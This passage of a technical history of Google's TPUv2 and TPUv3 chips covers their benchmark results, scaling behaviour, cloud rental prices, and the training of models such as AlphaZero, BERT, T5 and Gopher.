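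The MLPerf results are the best evidence for comparing TPUv3 with Nvidia's Volta GPU. MLPerf fixes a model, a dataset and a target quality, and measures how long a machine takes to reach the target. Google and Nvidia both entered these five benchmarks in version 0.6, in May 2019. Each company tuned its own programs, and both used 16-bit multiplication. TPUv3 scored 1.8 times as high as TPUv2, and Volta 1.9 times, so the two were about equal.

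On Google's production models, Volta scored only 0.4, less than a quarter of TPUv3's score, but this is weak evidence about the hardware. The models ran on Volta in fp32, in which its peak speed is an eighth of its 16-bit speed, because Google's programmers used TPUs every day and had no reason to add the loss scaling that fp16 requires. The average for Volta also omits two of the six models, which could not run on the GPU because nobody had written the software for their embeddings.

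Google has a better argument on cost. Its engineers estimated that Volta's chip, adjusted for differences in manufacturing, is more than twice the size of either TPU, and that a 16-chip Volta system uses 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power as a 16-chip TPU system. They also cited rental prices, but Google sets those itself.

The training chips were also good at inference. TPUv2 ran one of TPUv1's benchmark networks 5.6 times as fast as TPUv1 and cut the response time from 122 to 44 milliseconds. With larger batches, it was 11 times as fast and still responded in 58 milliseconds. Because the chips use bfloat16 for both training and inference, engineers could skip quantization.

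### Scaling to 1,024 chips

In perfect linear scaling, 1,024 chips do 1,024 times the work of one. Google's engineers measured how close the six production models came to this on a TPUv3 pod:

| Model | Share of linear scaling | Equivalent in perfectly used chips |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, translation, speech recognition (three models) | 99% | 1,014 |
| AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi | 96% | 983 |
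| MLP0, an unpublished model | 40% | 410 |
| RankBrain, which ranks search results | 14% | 143 |

Embeddings limited the last two models. In an all-reduce, chips send large blocks of data to their neighbors, which a torus handles well. To look up embeddings, every chip exchanges many small pieces of data with chips all over the pod. Bisection bandwidth limits this traffic, and it grew more slowly than the number of chips. Norrie and colleagues reported that a larger successor to MLP0 reached 67%, partly because of better software.

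If these percentages compare examples processed per second, as is usual, they also leave out a drawback of large machines. More chips generally mean a larger minibatch, and beyond a certain size, doubling the minibatch no longer halves the number of training steps. Google's engineers cited research that found perfect scaling for minibatches of 256 to 8,192 examples. Split across 1,024 chips, a minibatch of 8,192 gives each chip only eight examples.

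The measured scaling of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that many companies use as a benchmark, depends heavily on the measurement rules. Google researchers had reported 77% of linear scaling on 1,024 TPUv3 chips, but Google's MLPerf entry reached only 52% on the same number. The higher figure excludes the time spent testing the network's accuracy, which MLPerf counts. MLPerf also requires a test after every four passes through the data, far more often than developers would normally run one. Nvidia's entry reached 41% under the MLPerf rules, but it used 1,536 GPUs, and efficiency usually falls as machines grow.

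ResNet-50 was also the only MLPerf 0.6 benchmark that could use more than 1,000 chips. In *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019), Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, who prepared Google's entry, named limits on minibatch size as one of the main obstacles. The image-recognition model that scaled at 99% resembles a larger ResNet, but Google trained it on a much bigger set of images.

### The comparison with supercomputers

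AlphaZero ran at about 70% of a TPUv3 pod's peak speed, or roughly 88 petaflops. Google's engineers compared this with the official supercomputer rankings, which use Linpack, a program that solves a large system of equations. They calculated that the pod delivered 10 times the performance per watt of the most efficient machines on the list and 44 times that of Tianhe, then the fourth-fastest supercomputer.

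They called the comparison imperfect. Its most serious flaw is that Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, whereas AlphaZero multiplied 16-bit ones. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits to multiply and a bfloat16 number has 8. A multiplier's area grows with the square of the number of digits, so a 64-bit multiplier is about 44 times as large as a bfloat16 one. One of the machines that the pod beat by a factor of 10, the Japanese supercomputer ABCI, contains 4,352 Volta GPUs. When both chips used 16 bits, Volta matched TPUv3 on MLPerf with far less than 10 times the power, so most of the tenfold gap must come from the difference in precision.

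Linpack also favors conventional machines because their operators can enlarge the system of equations until it keeps the whole machine busy, whereas AlphaZero was a real application. The 70% figure is good evidence that a pod could use its multipliers well, at least for a network that suited them.

### The 4,096-chip multipod

In 2020, Google connected four TPUv3 pods to find out how far training could scale. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes this "multipod" as a grid of 128×32 chips. The columns of 32 are still rings, but the rows of 128 are not, and the optical links between pods are slower than the links inside them. The chips therefore add gradients along the columns first. Each chip then holds only 1/32 of the gradient, so the rows carry 1/32 as much data. Each chip's routing table had only 1,024 entries,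 too few for 4,096 chips, so the team let each chip address only the others in its own row and column, which is enough for adding gradients this way.

The weight update had become another bottleneck. Normally every chip applies the same update to its full copy of the weights. When training BERT, a language model, on 512 chips, this took about 18% of each step. Kumar and colleagues made each chip update only the weights whose summed gradients it held after the adding phase. The chips then distributed the new weights instead of the gradients.

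The multipod trained four of the MLPerf 0.7 benchmarks in under half a minute each. Google ran them with TensorFlow and with JAX, a newer library that also uses XLA. These are the faster results for each:

| Benchmark | Task | Training time | Startup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | translation | 16 seconds | 4.9 minutes |
| BERT | language | 23 seconds | 17.3 minutes |
| SSD | finding objects in images | 28 seconds | 12.9 minutes |
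| ResNet-50 | image recognition | 28 seconds | 2.2 minutes |

The official time leaves out startup, during which the software compiles the program and prepares the machine. For BERT, startup took 44 times as long as training.

The TensorFlow versions of Transformer, SSD and ResNet-50 trained only about 2.7 times as fast as in the previous year, despite running on four times as many chips with better software. One reason is that the all-reduce takes almost the same time on any number of chips, while the computation per chip shrinks as chips are added. On 4,096 chips, the all-reduce took up 22% of each step for ResNet-50 and 27% for BERT. ResNet-50 also needed 88 passes through the data with a minibatch of 65,536 images, twice as many passes as with a minibatch of about 4,000, which offset half of the gain in speed.

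Transformer could not use such a large minibatch. It trained on only 2,048 examples at a time, fewer than the multipod's 8,192 cores, so the team had to split the network itself across groups of up to four cores. This made it 2.3 times as fast as on one core. Two other benchmarks used only part of the multipod. Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects in images, ran on 512 chips. A recommendation model with large embeddings ran on only 256, because communication canceled out the benefit of adding more.

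Kumar and colleagues report that Google's times beat those of Nvidia's V100 (Volta) and newer A100 systems. But Google entered the multipod in MLPerf's category for research and internal systems, while Nvidia entered its systems in the category for those customers could buy. Google Cloud's documentation lists a single pod of 1,024 chips as the largest TPUv3 slice.

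## Cloud rental and the models trained, 2017–2026

When Google announced TPUv2 in May 2017, it promised that companies would be able to rent boards through its cloud and that researchers could apply for free time on 1,000 boards through a program called the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Those 1,000 boards held 4,000 chips, almost as many as 16 pods. Renting them all for a year would have cost $57 million at the price Google charged when rental began.

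Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* give the dates of the steps that followed, with US prices per board:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2018 | TPUv2 boards in beta at $6.50 an hour |
| 18 June 2018 | Boards in Europe and Asia; preemptible boards in beta |
| 27 June 2018 | TPUv2 boards generally available |
| 24 July 2018 | Price cut to $4.50 an hour |
| 10 October 2018 | TPUv3 boards in beta |
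| 7 November 2018 | TPUv2 pods in alpha |
| 31 January 2019 | TPUv3 boards generally available |
| 7 May 2019 | TPUv2 and TPUv3 pods in beta |
| 5 December 2019 | TPUv2 and TPUv3 pods generally available |

A preemptible board costs about 70% less, but Google can take it back at any time. The price was $1.95 an hour at first and $1.35 after the July cut.

Outsiders therefore waited nine months after the announcement for a single board and two years for a pod. Even then, they could not order a pod online. In *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods*, Stone, the product manager for Cloud TPUs, told customers to contact a sales representative. He also wrote that Recursion Pharmaceuticals had cut a training run from over 24 hours on its own cluster to 15 minutes on a pod. He did not give the size of the cluster, so the example is weak evidence of the chips' performance.

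### Early limits

The first customers had to request a quota, explain how they wanted to use it, and use TensorFlow. Oh (2018), in *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform*, listed other limits. Some TensorFlow operations did not work on TPUs, and there were restrictions on reinforcement learning, on recurrent networks (then common in translation and speech recognition) and on networks that generate images. Customers also could not split one network across several chips, so a model had to fit in one chip's memory.

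Google filled these gaps gradually. In September 2018 it added experimental support for recurrent networks and for Mesh TensorFlow, a library that splits a network across chips. Support for PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow, arrived in April 2020. By then anyone could try an eight-core board for free in Colab, Google's online programming notebook. Until June 2021, a customer's program ran on a separate machine and reached the TPU over the network. Google then gave customers access to the host machines, where they could debug a program line by line next to the chips.

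### What the rental price bought

When the beta opened, Google also rented out Nvidia's P100, a GPU from the generation before Volta. InfoQ's *Google Cloud TPU for Machine Learning Acceleration is Now Available in Beta* gives its price as $1.46 an hour and its peak speed as about 21 teraflops in fp16. A TPU board cost more than four times as much per hour but was cheaper for its speed:

| | Price per hour | Peak teraflops | Price per peak teraflops-hour |
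|---|---|---|---|
| P100 GPU, February 2018 | $1.46 | 21 | 7.0 cents |
| TPUv2 board, February 2018 | $6.50 | 180 | 3.6 cents |
| TPUv2 board, July 2018 | $4.50 | 180 | 2.5 cents |

Peak speed is only a rough guide, because programs use different shares of it. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, compared the two chips on the larger version of the original Transformer, a translation model. Eight P100s took 3.5 days and eight TPUv2 chips took 0.81 days. At February 2018 prices, the GPUs would have cost about $980 and the two TPU boards about $250. The comparison probably favors the TPU, because the GPU time is the one that the Transformer's inventors reported in 2017, and the TPU run may have benefited from later software. Most of the paper's authors also worked at Google.

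DAWNBench, a contest at Stanford, offers somewhat better evidence because other teams could enter their best GPU programs. One category was the cost of training an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy. Saeta (2018), in *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*, reports that Google won this category at $49.30 on one board. Google's ResNet-50 entry cost $58.53. After the contest, Google copied two changes to the training procedure from fast.ai, which had come third, and its ResNet-50 training time fell from 8.9 to 3.5 hours. Better training methods thus saved more than the difference in price per teraflops between the TPU and the P100.

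AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reached a less favorable conclusion. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) assumes that a customer rents one board without a break for three years, which would have cost about $171,000:

180,000 gigaflops / $171,000 ≈ 1.05 gigaflops per dollar.

AI Impacts concluded that TPUs were not competitive with the cheapest GPUs, or even with the cheapest cloud computing. But by the same calculation, the rented P100 provided only 0.55 gigaflops per dollar, so GPUs in Google's own cloud were no cheaper than TPUs.

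GPUs were cheapest when bought rather than rented. A 10-teraflop card matches the TPU's 1.05 gigaflops per dollar if it costs $9,500, and consumer cards of about that speed sold for a small fraction of that price. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the TPU, since the rent includes electricity, cooling and repairs. Still, a group that could keep a few cards busy for three years was better off buying them, while renting made more sense for a group that needed 64 chips for four days. AI Impacts also made its calculation before the price cut and before preemptible boards, which offered about 5 gigaflops per dollar at $1.35 an hour.

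Google's engineers favored TPUs in 2020 because they compared rental prices for both TPUs and GPUs. A Volta GPU in Google's cloud cost 1.6 to 2.9 times as much per hour as a TPU chip. The higher figure is presumably for TPUv2, the slower chip. Volta was 1.9 times as fast as TPUv2 on MLPerf, so at 2.9 times the price it did about two thirds as much work per dollar. The result for TPUv3 is almost the same, because Volta was about as fast and cost 1.6 times as much.

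TPUs were therefore the better deal for Google Cloud customers whose programs ran well on both chips. This does not show that TPUs were cheaper to make or run, because Google set both prices. In July 2018 it cut the TPU's price by 31% without changing the chip, and called the new price promotional.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 TPU v1s to play the games and TPU v2s to train the networks on those games. It had trained the networks for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, on GPUs.

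DeepMind's two papers give different numbers of TPUv2s. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017 preprint) gives 64, while the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), gives 16. Neither specifies whether these are chips or boards. The preprint probably counts chips and the journal version boards, since 16 boards carry 64 chips. This fits the training times for chess and shogi, which are 9 and 12 hours in both papers, and Google's 2017 announcement, which also used "TPU" for a whole board. The training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days for the same 700,000 steps, so DeepMind apparently retrained that version in a different way.

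In the nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUv1s played 44 million games, which would have taken a single TPUv1 about five years. The TPUv2s meanwhile ran 22 training steps a second, each on 4,096 positions. If there were 64 TPUv2 chips, they filled 16 boards, a quarter of a pod, and anyone could have rented that many boards for nine hours for $936 in February 2018. The TPUv1s were the expensive part of AlphaZero. The TPUv2s trained it fast enough to keep pace with them, and after four hours the program was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program.

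### BERT

In October 2018, Google published BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden in a text. *BERT* (2018) reports training two sizes for four days each, Base on 16 chips and Large on 64. The paper does not name the TPU generation, but it was almost certainly TPUv2, because a footnote links to Saeta's post about renting TPUv2 boards.

At July 2018 prices, BERT Large would have cost $6,900 to train. But Google's researchers used 16 boards connected by the pod's links, and outsiders could not rent boards connected this way until the alpha release in November. When the paper came out, they could not have repeated the experiment in the same way on Google's cloud.

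The links mattered because each training step was short. The researchers trained BERT Large for a million steps in four days, or about 0.35 seconds per step. The model has about 345 million weights, so sending its gradients once over 10-gigabit Ethernet would take 1.1 seconds, about three times as long as the step itself.

GPUs with a fast network could also train BERT. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) cites a report by Nvidia that 64 Volta GPUs trained a BERT model in 3.3 days. Training BERT required dozens of fast, well-connected chips for several days, and Google's researchers routinely had these in TPUv2 pods.

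### T5 and other models on TPUv3

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained T5, Google's next large language model, on slices of TPUv3 pods (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). T5 handles every task, from translation to answering questions, by turning one text into another. The largest version has 11 billion weights, which take up 44 gigabytes in fp32, more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on a TPUv3 chip. The team used Mesh TensorFlow to split both the network and the training examples across the chips.

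Raffel and colleagues also chose the model's shape to suit the hardware. To increase it from 3 billion to 11 billion weights, they kept the number of layers the same and made one part of each layer four times as wide, because TPUs are most efficient at multiplying large matrices. The new width of 65,536 is a multiple of 128, so it fills the MXU's grid exactly.

The largest T5 processed about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. *Primer* (2021), a paper on a more efficient language model, gives the training time as 10,249 days of TPUv3 use, citing Patterson and colleagues. That would take a full pod 10 days, or half a pod 20. These must be chip-days rather than board-days, because the 86 megawatt-hours that Patterson and colleagues give for the run works out at about 350 watts per device. They measured an average of 283 watts for a TPUv3 chip and its share of the server,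 before cooling and other overheads.

They also estimated the energy for three other Google models trained on TPUv3:

| Model | Weights | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 MWh |
| Meena, a chatbot | 2.6 billion | 232 MWh |
| GShard, a translation model | 600 billion | 24 MWh |
| Switch Transformer, a language model | 1.5 trillion | 179 MWh |

Meena, the smallest model, used the most energy. The two largest used less because they are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their weights for each token. If each chip drew 350 watts, Meena's training would have occupied a full pod for about 27 days.

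Raffel and colleagues published T5's weights, so outsiders could adapt the model without repeating its training. Adapting it still took a lot of hardware. For *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020), researchers adapted three copies of the 11-billion-weight version, each on its own rented slice of 128 chips.

### Gopher

DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, was too large for one pod. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the weights, and the running averages that the training method keeps for each of them, take up 2.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 80 chips before they processed any text.

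Time was the bigger problem. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in backpropagation. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes

6 × 280 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations.

A TPUv3 pod running at its peak of 126 petaflops would need 46 days for this, and real programs run well below the peak.

DeepMind therefore connected several pods and divided the work in two ways. Inside a pod, it split the layers and the examples across the chips. This required a lot of communication, but ICI was fast enough to keep the overhead to about 10%. Between pods, where the network was slower, it used pipelining, in which each pod holds some of the layers and passes its results to the pod with the next ones. This sends much less data. The team found that pipelining was unnecessary for any model that fitted into a single pod of 1,024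 chips, which made medium-sized models much simpler to train.

DeepMind kept Gopher's weights in bfloat16 with stochastic rounding to save memory, but later found that this did not work quite as well as keeping them in fp32. Gopher, trained on chips that had been in service since 2018, still beat the best earlier language models on 100 of 124 tasks.

By then Google's researchers were dividing their work among three TPU generations. *Primer* used 1,146 days of TPUv2 time to search for a better network design, then trained medium-sized models on TPUv3 and the largest on TPUv4.

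### Still for rent in 2026

In June 2026, Google Cloud's *TPU v2* page still listed five sizes of TPUv2, from a single board to a full pod, all with "End date not yet set" as the entry for the end of support. In September, the seven sizes of TPUv3 had the same entry. The TPUv2 page also states that a slice has "512 chips", a mistake for the 512 cores of a full pod. Google therefore still supported both generations, but the listings don't show how many chips were left or how heavily customers used them.

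Google had long since moved its main training to newer chips. It trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, the sixth generation, which became generally available in December 2024. Ironwood, the seventh, followed in March 2026, and Vahdat announced a separate training chip, TPU 8t, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Some new services also left out the old chips. In August 2023, Google expanded TPU support in its Kubernetes service, which manages large groups of machines, but listed only TPU v4 and TPU v5e.

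TPUv2 and TPUv3 have lasted longer than analysts usually assume. AI Impacts expected a life of three years, and *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) assumes six years for newer TPUs. By 2026, TPUv2 had been in service for nine years and TPUv3 for eight.

An old board is cheap to keep running. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 221 watts for a TPUv2 chip and its share of the server. With cooling, a board therefore draws about one kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A small fraction of the 2018 rent of $4.50 an hour would cover that. Software support is probably cheap too, because Google has kept the basic design through Ironwood and can reuse much of its compiler work.

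The stronger reason to retire the boards is that newer chips could make better use of their power and space. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that peak performance per watt of design power rose 30-fold from TPUv2 to Ironwood. A data center that is short of power therefore loses more than the money it spends on electricity when it keeps a TPUv2 board, because a newer chip could do far more computing with the same power.
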